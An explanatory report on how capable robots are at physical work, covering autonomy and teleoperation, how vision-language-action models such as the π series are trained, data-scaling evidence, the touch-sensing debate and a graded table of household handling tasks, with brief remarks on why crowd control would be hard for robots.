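# Robots for Physical Work and Crowd Control: What They Can Do and When They Might Replace People

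## What it takes for a robot to do a person's physical work

A robot is a machine that takes in measurements, computes a movement from them and carries it out. Robots have worked in factories for about sixty years, mostly as arms that lift, load and weld. The world's stock of factory robots reached a record five million in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a press release from the International Federation of Robotics, a body of robot makers, national associations and research institutes. That is 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots in 2025, 354,000 of them in China. About 59% of the new robots went to handling and machine tending (loading and unloading another machine) and 16% to welding and soldering, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock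 crosses 5 million mark*, which relays the federation's data.

Most of the five million machines counted as industrial robots repeat a fixed program, so their number does not show that robots already do much of what human hands do. The count uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot, which appears in the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). It describes an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes", where an axis is one direction in which the machine can move. Someone must be able to change the program, but the definition does not require a camera or any ability to cope with a surprise. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot capabilities for the research institute Epoch AI, leaves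 out the large majority of deployed industrial robots because they follow scripts or a person steers them.

### A welding arm and an untidy bedroom

A robot arm in a car factory may weld the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Engineers program its path in advance, a conveyor brings every frame to the same spot, and a fence keeps people away. The arm measures its own joint angles and uses them to correct its motors, but in the simplest case it doesn't need to sense the car. If a frame arrived turned by twenty degrees, the arm would miss the joint. It works because people have removed the variation from its surroundings. A place arranged this way is called a structured environment.

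In Rivière and Denain's version of tidying a bedroom, the robot works in a room it has never been in. It puts dirty clothes in a laundry bag and books or toys in drawers, and makes a bed that someone has slept in. A person may tell it where each kind of thing belongs, but not where the things are lying, so the robot has to repeatedly sense, decide and act. Cameras record the room. Software picks out a shirt on the floor, classes it as laundry, and chooses a place to grip it and a route for the arm. Motors then move the arm and close the gripper. This changes the scene (perhaps a sleeve has caught under the bed leg), so the robot has to measure again before it does anything else.

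Some systems divide the decisions between two models. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements, while a general-purpose AI model checks the proposed movements and can overrule them. The AI company Anthropic tested this arrangement and found that the supervision still lowers performance somewhat overall, although the strongest general-purpose models help on tasks that the VLA can't do alone.

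The bedroom is an unstructured environment, meaning a place that isn't arranged for the robot and where objects, people and layout change unpredictably. Some places are more structured than others. A warehouse has standard shelves and a flat floor, a street has lanes and rules but also pedestrians, and a building site changes every day.

A robot is autonomous when it perceives, decides and acts without a person steering it during the task. The same machine can be autonomous for one task and not for another. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot, for example, unloads boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right container. The alternative to autonomy is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. Companies use teleoperation to get the work done, to rescue a stuck robot, and to record training examples, so seeing a person steer a robot with a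 headset and controllers doesn't show what the robot can do alone.

An intervention is any moment when a person must help, reset or take over from the robot. Loki Robotics, which makes a wheeled cleaning robot, claims to have run eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but says that many unusual cases needed teleoperation. Without a count of those cases, it is hard to tell how much labour the robot saved. Needing help once a week would still leave a large saving, while needing it every ten minutes may leave none.

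The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task to a stated standard. In a ten-step task where each step works 95% of the time, a robot finishes only about 60% of its attempts if the failures are independent and it can't recover from them. Companies also publish percentages that measure other things. For example, Rivière and Denain cite a bed-making robot from Galaxea AI with 78% "instruction accuracy", which is not the share of attempts in which it made the bed.

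Transfer means doing a learned task with objects, or in places, that were not in the training data. The welding arm does not need it. In a home, transfer is most of the problem, because people don't want to retrain a robot whenever they buy something new, such as a duvet. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose models for robots, claims that its π0.5 model can transfer what it learned. The model trained on data from about 104 homes and then tidied bedrooms in others, though it often failed on the first try. Rivière and Denain regard transfer as the main bottleneck for robots outside narrow, predefined jobs.

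### The main forms of robot

The fixed arm is the oldest form of robot for physical work, and it suits jobs where the work can be brought to it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that in 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, used a computer-controlled arm and hand to pick up and stack blocks. The most common hand on such arms is still a mid-1960s design with two parallel fingers that move together and apart. Suction cups are the other usual choice. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

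Mobile robots tend to be built for one type of terrain. Wheeled robots suit flat floors and use little energy. Rivière and Denain give them a battery life of 10 to 20 hours, compared with two hours for the best quadrupeds, four-legged robots built for rough ground. Amazon's wheeled Proteus carries up to 400 kg across a warehouse at walking pace, but robots like it struggle on slopes and rubble. Drones can fly over obstacles and into places such as boilers and mine shafts, and long-endurance models can stay in the air for about two hours.

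A humanoid has a head, a torso and two arms, on legs or on a wheeled base. The argument for this shape is that people have put door handles, shelves and tools where human arms reach, so a humanoid could in principle take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. The chief executive of Figure, which makes humanoids, describes the choice as one between millions of specialised robot types and a single general one.

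Brooks accepts that this is the argument for humanoids but thinks it fails because their hands aren't good enough. He argues that a humanoid that can't handle things as well as a person has no advantage over a cheaper special-purpose machine, and he calls the idea that humanoids will match people at manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company builds wheeled robots for warehouses. But Rivière and Denain, who judged each task by whichever robot did it best, also found that humanoids are rarely the best form for industrial work. They see a stronger case for them in homes.

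### Why easy things are hard

The bedroom tasks would be easy for a ten-year-old, but skills that come easily to people can be hard to give to machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests with comparative ease, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives two examples. In the 1950s, computers could already multiply ten-digit numbers, which is hard for people to do in their heads. Software took until the 2010s to match people at the easy task of drawing a box around every cat in a photograph.

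Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for roughly a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, grasping a cup feels effortless because it relies on old, unconscious mechanisms, while arithmetic feels difficult because people are new to it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects both the observation and the explanation in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), published in AI as Normal Technology. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it looks true only because researchers ignore most tasks, including many that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The tasks that remain will show the pattern Moravec described. Narayanan also thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robots. Computer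 vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning improved it abruptly around 2012 and 2013.

This objection to forecasting from the paradox seems right, because the fact that toddlers can do something is no evidence of how many years machines will need to do it. Robots are still much worse at using their hands than at moving around, but the reason has more to do with physics than with evolution.

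Manipulation means grasping, moving, inserting, folding or otherwise changing objects by contact, and it leaves less room for error than navigation. A robot crossing a room can be 10 cm off its path and simply measure its position again and correct. A gripper that is 10 cm off when it reaches for a glass misses it or knocks it over. Even in the right position, the gripper has to hold the glass firmly enough not to drop it and gently enough not to break it. The glass may also shift when the fingers touch it, which makes the last camera image out of date, and the hand often blocks the camera's view. Rivière and Denain add that skills practised in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably for navigation than for manipulation.

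The market shows the same pattern. According to the International Federation of Robotics, suppliers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, where the main job is to carry things from one place to another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes robots as struggling in unstructured environments and names self-driving vehicles as a notable exception. These vehicles normally don't have to touch anything but the road.

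How much touch matters is disputed. An article on Robohub, a robotics news site, argues that robots have relied for decades on cameras and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, while avoiding physical contact, and that they can't reach human competence that way. Brooks agrees, citing problems listed by his colleague Benjie Holson. Holson wrote that the people who steer robots to record training data feel almost no force through the controls, and that the robot's hands have nothing like the sensors in human skin. Judging from videos, he estimated the precision at about 1 to 3 cm, which is enough for handling towels.

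Holson also published a set of household challenges that he expected to expose these limits. He has since partly changed his mind. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what robots can do with cameras and simple grippers, after Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter without force sensing. A person had steered the robot through each task hundreds of times, and a model learned from the recordings. It is uncertain how broadly this result applies, because Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it was trained on those particular locks.

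Rivière and Denain find that autonomy generally works where the environment is "controlled or forgiving". Crowd control means observing, directing, containing, moving or dispersing a large gathering and detaining individuals in it, in an environment that is neither controlled nor forgiving. A robot doing that work would have to find its way among people who move unpredictably and may resist. It would also have to make contact with people's bodies rather than boxes, and a bad grip can injure someone.

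### How to read a robot video

Much of the public evidence about robots is video that somebody chose to show. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *How to make a good robot video* advises researchers to aim for one to three minutes and says that a good video "selectively highlights the most interesting parts" of the work. This is sensible advice for explaining research, but viewers can learn little from such a video about how often the robot works.

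1. Was the robot autonomous? Payne, in *Hizook on video ethics in robotics research*, an older note on what researchers should disclose, separates autonomy from teleoperation and also from scripting, where the robot plays back a prepared motion. The three can look identical on film. The company 1X has shown its Neo humanoid watering plants, apparently without autonomy.

2. Is the film sped up? Videos of robots tidying bedrooms often run at up to ten times real speed. People walking past in the background, or water running from a tap, can give the true rate away.

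3. Where are the cuts? A cut can hide a failure, a reset or a helping hand. Figure's hour of unedited package sorting is worth more than a polished minute for this reason, whatever one thinks of the robot's pace.

4. Had the robot met this place and these objects before? Rivière and Denain's rule is that a viewer should not assume transfer unless the demonstration explicitly shows it. A new room with familiar objects is also a weaker test than a new room with new ones.

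5. What did people do off camera, or before filming began? In a Berkeley demonstration of shelf assembly, the robot positioned the planks and a human drove all the screws. One plank had special handles for the robot to hold. Cables deserve a look too, since they may supply power, computing or physical support.

6. How many attempts failed? A single success is compatible with a robot that works nearly always and with one that worked on the fortieth try. Only a count of attempts, with the standard for success fixed beforehand, separates the two.

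## How robots are trained to act

Engineers can program a welding arm's path in advance, but they can't program one for every way a shirt might land on the floor. Developers therefore collect examples of the task, usually by having a person steer the robot, and train a neural network to produce similar movements. Roboticists call the result a policy, which is a rule for choosing the robot's next action from its current sensor readings.

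A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built from a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web. Physical Intelligence's π models are a good example because the company has published how they work. The first was *π0* (2024), followed by π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7.

### From camera image to movement

Suppose someone tells a wheeled robot with two arms to "clean the bedroom". Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe what happens from then on:

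1. Four cameras record the scene, one on each wrist and two between the arms. The robot also reads its joint angles, the positions of its grippers and the height of its torso. Software converts the pictures, the readings and the words of the instruction into tokens, which are lists of numbers in a common format, so that a single network can process all of them.

2. The network writes down the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow".

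3. A smaller network, the action expert, computes 50 movements, enough for one second. Each movement is a list of 18 or 19 numbers, which set target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and a speed for the wheels.

4. Simple controllers drive the motors towards these targets, 50 times a second.

5. The robot looks again and plans the next second. It doesn't have to finish the old plan first. With π0.6, according to *RL Token* (2026), a robot may carry out only the first 20 of the 50 movements before it plans again.

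At that rate, the robot makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds and moves without using new camera images in between. This is fine for handling a pillow, but a person can move a hand a long way before the next plan. π0.5 also has no separate software for planning a route or checking for collisions, so whether the arm avoids a lamp depends on what the network has learned.

The action expert starts with 50 rows of random numbers and turns them into a usable movement in ten small corrections:

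new movements = current movements + 0.1 × predicted correction

Developers train the network by mixing recorded movements with random noise and having it predict the correction that leads back to the recording. This technique, called flow matching, is related to the methods that image generators use. It helps when a task can be done well in more than one way. If demonstrators reached round the left side of a mug in half the recordings and the right side in the other half, a network that learned the average movement would drive the gripper into the mug. A network trained with flow matching can produce a movement that goes round one side.

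Writing down the next step in words helps mostly during training. A robot trained to do this kept much of the benefit even when it skipped the writing at run time. Black and colleagues also tested the robot with steps chosen by a human expert and by GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that had no training on robot data. The robot scored highest when its own model chose the steps, lower when the expert did, and lowest when GPT-4 did.

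### Imitation and its errors

Developers train a VLA mainly by imitation learning. They choose the network's adjustable numbers, θ, so as to maximise

Σ log π(a | o, ℓ; θ)

where the sum runs over all recorded examples. Here o is what the robot's sensors measured, ℓ is the instruction, a is the sequence of movements the demonstrator made next, and π is the probability that the network gives to that sequence. The π0 model has 3.3 billion adjustable numbers. Training raises the probability of the demonstrator's movements, but the formula has no term for whether the pillow ended up on the bed.

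A robot trained on human demonstrations runs into trouble once it makes a small mistake. If the gripper stops 1 cm to the left of where demonstrators usually had it, the camera images differ a little from the training images. The next movement is then a little worse, which takes the robot further from anything it was shown. Demonstrators are good at the task, so they rarely record how to recover from such a position.

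The longer a task is, the more it matters that a robot can recover from its mistakes. Let T be the number of decisions in a task and ε the chance that any one of them puts the robot in a situation unlike those it was trained on. If the robot always recovers at once, it makes about εT bad decisions per task on average. If it never recovers, every decision after the first such mistake is bad too, and the average rises to about εT²/2. A robot that makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds makes 1,500 decisions in a ten-minute task. If it makes one such mistake in 10,000 decisions, it averages 0.15 bad decisions per task with immediate recovery and more than 100 with no recovery. Real robots fall between these extremes.

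Planning a whole second at a time reduces the number of decisions, but a robot that carries out more of each plan also goes longer without responding to new observations. Another remedy is to train on messier data. Physical Intelligence trained π0 in two stages. Pretraining used about 10,000 hours of recordings, including the company's own data from seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks. Fine-tuning then used 5 to 100 or more hours of good demonstrations of one task. *π0* argues that the varied, lower-quality recordings help because they contain mistakes and recoveries, which polished demonstrations lack.

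### Learning from the robot's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, the robot tries a task, receives a score, and adjusts its policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Its attempts include positions that demonstrators never reach. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a version that trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from people. A second network, the value function, estimates how well an attempt is going. Training uses these estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected, and at run time the operator can request actions labelled better.

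*RL Token*, from April 2026, adds reinforcement learning on top of π0.6 while the robot practises. The method stores every attempt and keeps learning from old ones, even those an earlier version of the policy made. Reusing attempts is useful because practice on a real robot is slow, and somebody usually has to put the objects back after each try.

π0.7 takes a different approach to bad attempts. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained the model on failures and clumsy attempts along with good demonstrations. They labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot runs, the prompt asks for high speed, top quality and no mistakes. Without the labels, the model would learn a mixture of good and bad habits.

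Physical Intelligence claims that π0.7 operates an espresso machine about as well as specialised models the company had tuned with reinforcement learning. It also claims that a robot on which no laundry examples had been collected folded a T-shirt as well as expert human operators did on their first tries at steering that robot. The comparison is sensible, but people are much worse at folding T-shirts when steering an unfamiliar machine than when using their hands.

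### Removing one source of data at a time

The π0.5 project also tested which data a household robot needs. Its most relevant data were about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, the other 97.6% of the examples came from robot arms fixed to surfaces in many other homes, various robots in laboratories, and web data such as image captions and questions about pictures. The company retrained the model, leaving out one of these three sources each time, and compared the results.

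In the main test, the robot faced five objects in a kitchen it had never seen, and had to move one of them into a drawer or a sink. The testers placed the correct object farther away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction should pick it only about 20% of the time. Some objects were of familiar kinds, such as tongs and cups. The unfamiliar ones were a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and safety goggles, and the robot had to put these in a drawer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's online account of the project, gives these results:

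| Training data | Familiar kinds: chose the right object | Familiar kinds: put it in the right place | Unfamiliar kinds: chose the right object | Unfamiliar kinds: put it in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

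Web data made no difference with familiar objects but clearly helped with unfamiliar ones, probably because the web contains pictures of far more things than any robot has handled. Removing the data from fixed arms in other homes caused the largest loss. The robot then chose the right unfamiliar object 33% of the time, not far above the 20% expected if it ignored the instruction. It still put away nearly all the objects it chose correctly, so its main problem was identifying which object the instruction meant. Removing the laboratory data seems to have impaired the robot's handling of objects as well as its choice of them, because it chose correctly 67% of the time but finished the task only 49% of the time.

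These percentages come from a small test by the company that makes the model. The full model did better on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones, probably because of the particular five objects and the single drawer task. But the drop from 94% to 33% is too large to explain that way.

Black and colleagues also varied the number of homes in the wheeled-robot data from 3 to 104 and tested the robot in new rooms. Performance generally rose with the number of homes. With 104 homes, the model did about as well as one that had trained in the test rooms. A model trained on the 104 homes alone, without the other data, did much worse. Figure has since tested its own robots in 30 homes.

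### What pretraining adds

The household tests of π0.5 used ten trials per task for each version of the model, which is too few to measure a success rate precisely. A robot that succeeds half of the time in the long run is likely to score between 20% and 80% in ten trials, and between about 36% and 64% in 50 trials.

Toyota Research Institute ran a larger comparison, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), with 1,800 real trials and over 47,000 simulated ones. Each policy had 50 real trials per task and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. The team pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it for individual tasks, and compared it with networks of the same design, each trained on a single task. The robots, which were pairs of arms at a table, were given short tasks, such as turning a mug the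 right way up, and long ones, such as coring an apple, slicing it, and wiping the knife. The people judging the real trials did not know which policy was running, and they used an overlay on the camera image to put the objects back in the same positions for each policy.

After fine-tuning, the pretrained models beat the single-task models on all tasks combined, and they needed only a third to a fifth of the data to reach the same performance. A pretrained model learning to set a breakfast table with 15% of the demonstrations beat a single-task model trained on all of them. Pretraining helped more when conditions changed. In simulation, it gave a clear gain on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 after the team changed features such as lighting, colours and camera positions.

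The results were less encouraging without fine-tuning. In eight comparisons on real robots, the pretrained model did worse than the single-task model in three and showed no clear difference in the other five. The Toyota team suspects that the model's small language component was partly responsible and saw early signs that larger VLAs do better. Physical Intelligence's claim that π0.7 works without task-specific training is consistent with this, but nobody seems to have tested that model under Toyota's conditions.

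The team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise" because they run too few trials to detect effects of the usual size. The team's own models also sometimes failed in odd ways. In one simulated task, the fine-tuned model left the robot motionless in 89 of 200 attempts.

### Where the data come from

Teleoperation gives the most directly usable data because it records both what the robot's cameras saw and how its joints moved. It is also expensive, since each hour of data takes an hour of robot time and an hour of a person's time. Toyota's multi-year effort produced 468 hours on real robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists over 270,000 hours of real manipulation data at the company Generalist AI, but notes that the figure comes from a company blog without peer review. Xiaomi claims over 100,000 hours for a model that *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites.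 Teleoperation mostly leaves out force, as Holson observed.

People can also record training data more cheaply without a robot, by doing tasks with a handheld gripper that has a camera on it. Toyota's team collected 32 hours of data covering 129 tasks this way, compared with 468 hours covering 362 tasks recorded on robots.

Video of people costs even less to collect, because people do housework anyway and only need to wear a camera. *EgoScale* (2026) used up to 20,000 hours of it. But video contains no motor commands, and a human hand has more fingers and joints than a gripper, so developers still need some robot data to translate human movements into robot movements. The camera also can't record how hard the person squeezed.

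Once someone has modeled the objects and their physics, a robot can make huge numbers of attempts in simulation without breaking anything. Engineers train the balance controllers of walking robots this way. Simulation is less reliable for manipulation, where success can depend on the exact friction of a cup or the way a cloth folds, and the contact forces the simulator calculates may be wrong.

When a robot learns from its own practice, it learns from real physics and its own mistakes. Practice takes robot time and supervision, and a robot that never succeeds at a task learns little from trying. Practice could record touch if the robot had the sensors, but the π models work from camera images and joint readings.

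Developers can get more out of video by training a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. A robot can use it to compare plans before moving. *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the software proposes several sequences of actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and the robot follows the sequence with the best predicted result. π0.7 instead uses a world model to generate a picture of what the cameras should see shortly, such as a gripper closed around the fridge handle, and the policy then works towards that picture. This world model started as an image-editing model and also learned from video of people, so the robot benefits indirectly from data with no robot in them.

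*World Action Agent* (2026) notes that even with world models, developers still need robot data to turn predicted changes in a scene into movements that a particular robot can carry out. A predicted picture of a hand around a glass also doesn't show how tightly to hold it.

### Does more data reliably make better robots?

Language models have improved predictably. Each tenfold increase in data, model size or computing power cuts the reducible part of their prediction error by roughly the same percentage, a pattern known as a power law. According to *Physical AI*, some of these trends hold over increases of more than ten million times. If robots followed the same pattern, a company could work out in advance how much data it needed for a given level of performance.

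There is some evidence that robots perform better when their models are pretrained on more data. *EgoScale* compared models pretrained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video of people. As the hours increased, prediction error fell steadily and real robots scored higher after further training, with no sign of diminishing returns. Toyota's comparison also found smooth gains from more pretraining data. Generalist AI reports a power law for its 270,000 hours of data, although its smaller models stopped improving.

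Much of the other evidence concerns only prediction error. *Mind to Hand* (2025) could predict how its model's error would fall when robot data were limited. *RoboJEPA* (2026) found that a world model's prediction error falls predictably as computing power increases, though a slightly more complicated curve fitted better than a plain power law. These results are useful to developers, but they can't tell from a lower prediction error how often a robot will drop a glass. The range of scales tested is also narrow. The video data in *EgoScale* grew by a factor of 20, far less than the range for language models.

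*The Curse of Precision* (2026) measured failures directly. It used three tasks: inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball. Computer programs supplied the demonstrations, so it was easy to vary their number, N. In all three tasks the failure rate fell as a power law:

failure rate = A × N⁻ᵇ

A and b are constants that depend on the task. Even predictable improvement can require far more data. For example, if ten times as much data halved the failure rate, going from 20% failures to 1% would take about 20,000 times as much data.

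Tasks that require more precision need even more data. For a fixed success rate, the logarithm of N rose in a straight line with 1/(P − c), where P is the error that the task permits and c is a constant of the system. The amount of data needed therefore rises ever more steeply as P approaches c. If c were 1 mm and tightening the tolerance from 3 mm to 2 mm took ten times as much data, tightening it further to 1.5 mm would multiply the amount by another hundred. Putting a towel in a basket and inserting a plug may therefore need very different amounts of data, even if the same robot does both.

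The number of hours is also a poor measure of how much a robot can learn from them. *Physical AI* explains that robot recordings are so similar that many are effectively repeats. *Teach and Grow* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that variety in places and objects often helps more than further examples of the same situation, which fits what Black and colleagues found with their 104 homes. *Teach and Grow* also notes that the existing laws mostly describe training before a robot goes to work and don't cover a robot that keeps learning on the job.

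### The dispute over data and touch

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots can't soon repeat the success of language models, because the data don't exist. He puts the gap at 100,000 years, roughly the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Generalist AI's 270,000 hours of data come to about 31 years. Goldberg thinks engineers should first use conventional methods to get robots working in narrow jobs, where they can collect data while earning money.

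People who expect scale to be enough can reply that a robot doesn't have to learn everything from robot data. The π0.5 experiment supports them, because the model already had a broad knowledge of objects from the web and needed only about 400 hours of data from the right kind of robot to become useful in new homes. Robots can also learn from video of people, and *EgoScale* calls this transfer of skill "fundamentally a scaling phenomenon". Robot data are growing quickly too, from about 10,000 hours for π0 in 2024 to the 270,000 that Generalist AI claimed in 2025, though the two companies may count hours differently.

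These replies weaken the comparison with text, since nobody has shown that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, but they don't show that the present amount is nearly enough. In the same experiment, web data couldn't replace data from other robots. Goldberg's proposal is also compatible with the view that robots need data on a very large scale, because using robots for paid work is one of the few ways to collect millions of hours of varied data.

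Brooks argues that companies training humanoids on video of people are collecting the wrong data, and that more hours of it would not solve the problem. He says speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers already knew how to record sound and pictures in a form that kept the important information. There is no comparable way to record touch. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, and a video of someone buttoning a shirt contains none of their signals.

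Robots have done more with cameras than this argument suggests. Toyota's robots cored and sliced apples in some attempts even though their model received no data from touch sensors, and Holson changed his mind after seeing a robot turn a key. One reason may be that joint readings are a rough substitute for touch. If the software orders a gripper to close fully and it stops halfway, there is something in it. Training on video of people also improved the robots in *EgoScale*, so robots can learn something about using hands from such video.

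But Brooks could be right about the tasks that remain. Toyota's success rates on its long, dexterous tasks were low, and *The Curse of Precision* suggests that the last millimetres of accuracy may take the most examples to learn. People often do that last part by feel. A good test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to train the same robot on equally large datasets with and without touch and compare the results on tasks like plugging in a cable.

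Precise control of force may not matter much for folding towels, since a robot can squeeze a towel too hard without harming it. It matters a great deal for a robot that has to hold a struggling person by the arm. The right amount of force changes from moment to moment and is hard to see, and there are few safe ways to record thousands of hours of training examples.

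## Handling objects in unfamiliar places

A robot may fold towels well in the laboratory where people recorded its training examples and then fail in the house next door. The broadest independent assessment of what robots can do with their hands is the one Rivière and Denain published in February 2026. They defined 11 handling tasks, wrote down what would count as doing each one, and compared these definitions with the best demonstrations and deployments they could find. They reviewed evidence and did not run any robots, so their grades depend on what companies chose to publish. They used five grades:

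1. Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task, and core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings.
2. Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
3. Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings with reasonable reliability, so a company could consider deploying them.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a small area or a narrow range of operations.
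5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

| Task | Grade in February 2026 | Closest demonstrations | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | Positioning the planks of a shelf | Screws, brackets, tools, unfamiliar models |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Grilled meat, an omelette, a peanut butter sandwich | Pasta, salad, learning new recipes |
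| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Plugging cables into ports that are easy to reach | Working inside a cramped case |
| Insert keys, straws or cards | Significant limits in lab | Turning a key, putting earphones in their case | Locks and cases not seen in training |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loading a dishwasher, wiping surfaces | One robot that does the whole job |
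| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Carrying a bag out of a building by lift | Taking the bag out of its bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Fetching a can and pouring | Accurate pouring, new plants |
| Sort parcels | Validated in lab | An hour of uncut sorting | Other parcel types, human speed |
| Fold laundry | Validated in lab | T-shirts, towels and jeans | Commercial use with mixed clothing |
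| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Every part of the task, in new homes | Success on the first try |
| Pick varied warehouse items | Production deployment | Daily work in warehouses | Mobility |

None of the 11 tasks was at the pilot stage. Warehouse picking was in production, and everything else was still in the laboratory.

The grades reflect how demanding each definition is as well as what robots can do. Professional chefs use a robot called Zippy to grill meat at about 60% of human speed. Cooking still gets the lowest grade because its definition requires a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and also new recipes learned from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot has managed. Plant watering gets a higher grade on weaker evidence. In one demonstration, a humanoid fetched the can, went to the plant and poured, so no part of the task was missing, although it poured water on the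 leaves and the floor.

Later evidence strengthens two of the grades but doesn't clearly raise either. Rivière and Denain saw no sign that Figure's robot could tidy anywhere except the room in its video. Figure has since tested the robot on making beds and tidying living rooms in 30 other homes, so two companies now claim this kind of transfer. But these were trials, not work for customers, so bedroom tidying still falls short of a pilot deployment.

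The grade for parcels was based on a one-hour video in which Figure's robot worked at about a quarter of the speed of an average worker, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) mentions a 200-hour autonomous logistics run. That would justify the pilot grade if the robot was sorting a customer's parcels rather than doing an endurance test for Figure.

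Even a striking video may not raise a grade. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a robot that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, closing a drawer with its hip because its hands were full. The article notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts. If each action worked 99% of the time, and any failure ended the attempt, the robot would finish all 61 actions in about 54% of its attempts. To clean a kitchen, it would also have to put clean things away and clear debris from the surfaces.

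### Why cloth, cables and keys are difficult

A robot can calculate where every corner of a book is from the book's shape and six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. A towel can't be described so briefly, because each part of it can bend separately, and a crumpled towel hides most of its own surface. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* calls explicit models of such objects "brittle and unreliable", so Figure's software goes directly from camera images to movements, without first working out the towel's shape.

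Much of the work in folding a towel comes before the first fold, when the robot has to separate one towel from the pile, find a corner, and spread the cloth out. Once the towel lies flat, it looks much like any other, and the folds are fairly routine. Figure's robot learned to trace an edge with its thumb, pinch corners, and return extra towels when it had picked up several at once.

Clothes are harder to handle because they have more parts and can start in more configurations. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. A robot takes about twenty times as long as a person to fold a T-shirt that starts inside out.

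A duvet is also hard to handle because of its size. A robot can't reach both sides of a double bed from one place, and pulling one corner moves cloth it has already straightened. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids making a bed together, each watching the other through its own cameras and correcting wrinkles as the fabric settles. The company gives no success rate for this.

A cable combines a stiff plug with a flexible tail. If the robot holds the tail and pushes, the cable bends and the plug stays where it is. If it holds the plug, the weight and springiness of the tail can twist the plug between its fingers. Rivière and Denain cite an experiment in which a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success but took 27 seconds for each one. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery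 packs. Flexible cables are mechanically harder to plug in, but a production line can present the same pack in the same position every time. Inside a PC case, the robot would also have to fit its hand between the components and route the cables through gaps it can hardly see.

Tight insertions are hard because small errors in angle matter as well as those in position. Suppose a pin has to go 20 mm into a hole that is 0.5 mm wider than the pin. Once fully in, the pin can tilt by only about 1.4 degrees before it touches both sides of the hole. If it tilts further on the way in, it can wedge, and pushing harder makes this worse. People solve the problem by feel, sliding the pin around until it drops into the hole and then wiggling it. A robot can do something similar if it detects the contact, or if its wrist or fingers give way slightly so that the hole guides the pin.

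Lacing a shoe requires threading a flexible object through small holes. Google DeepMind's robot succeeded in 70% of attempts at an easy version of this task after 2,000 demonstrations, but in 40% of attempts at a messier version, even with 3,000 demonstrations. ByteDance's GR-RL gets a lace through the eyelets in 83% of attempts and takes about five times as long as a person. Neither company showed its robot lacing other shoes.

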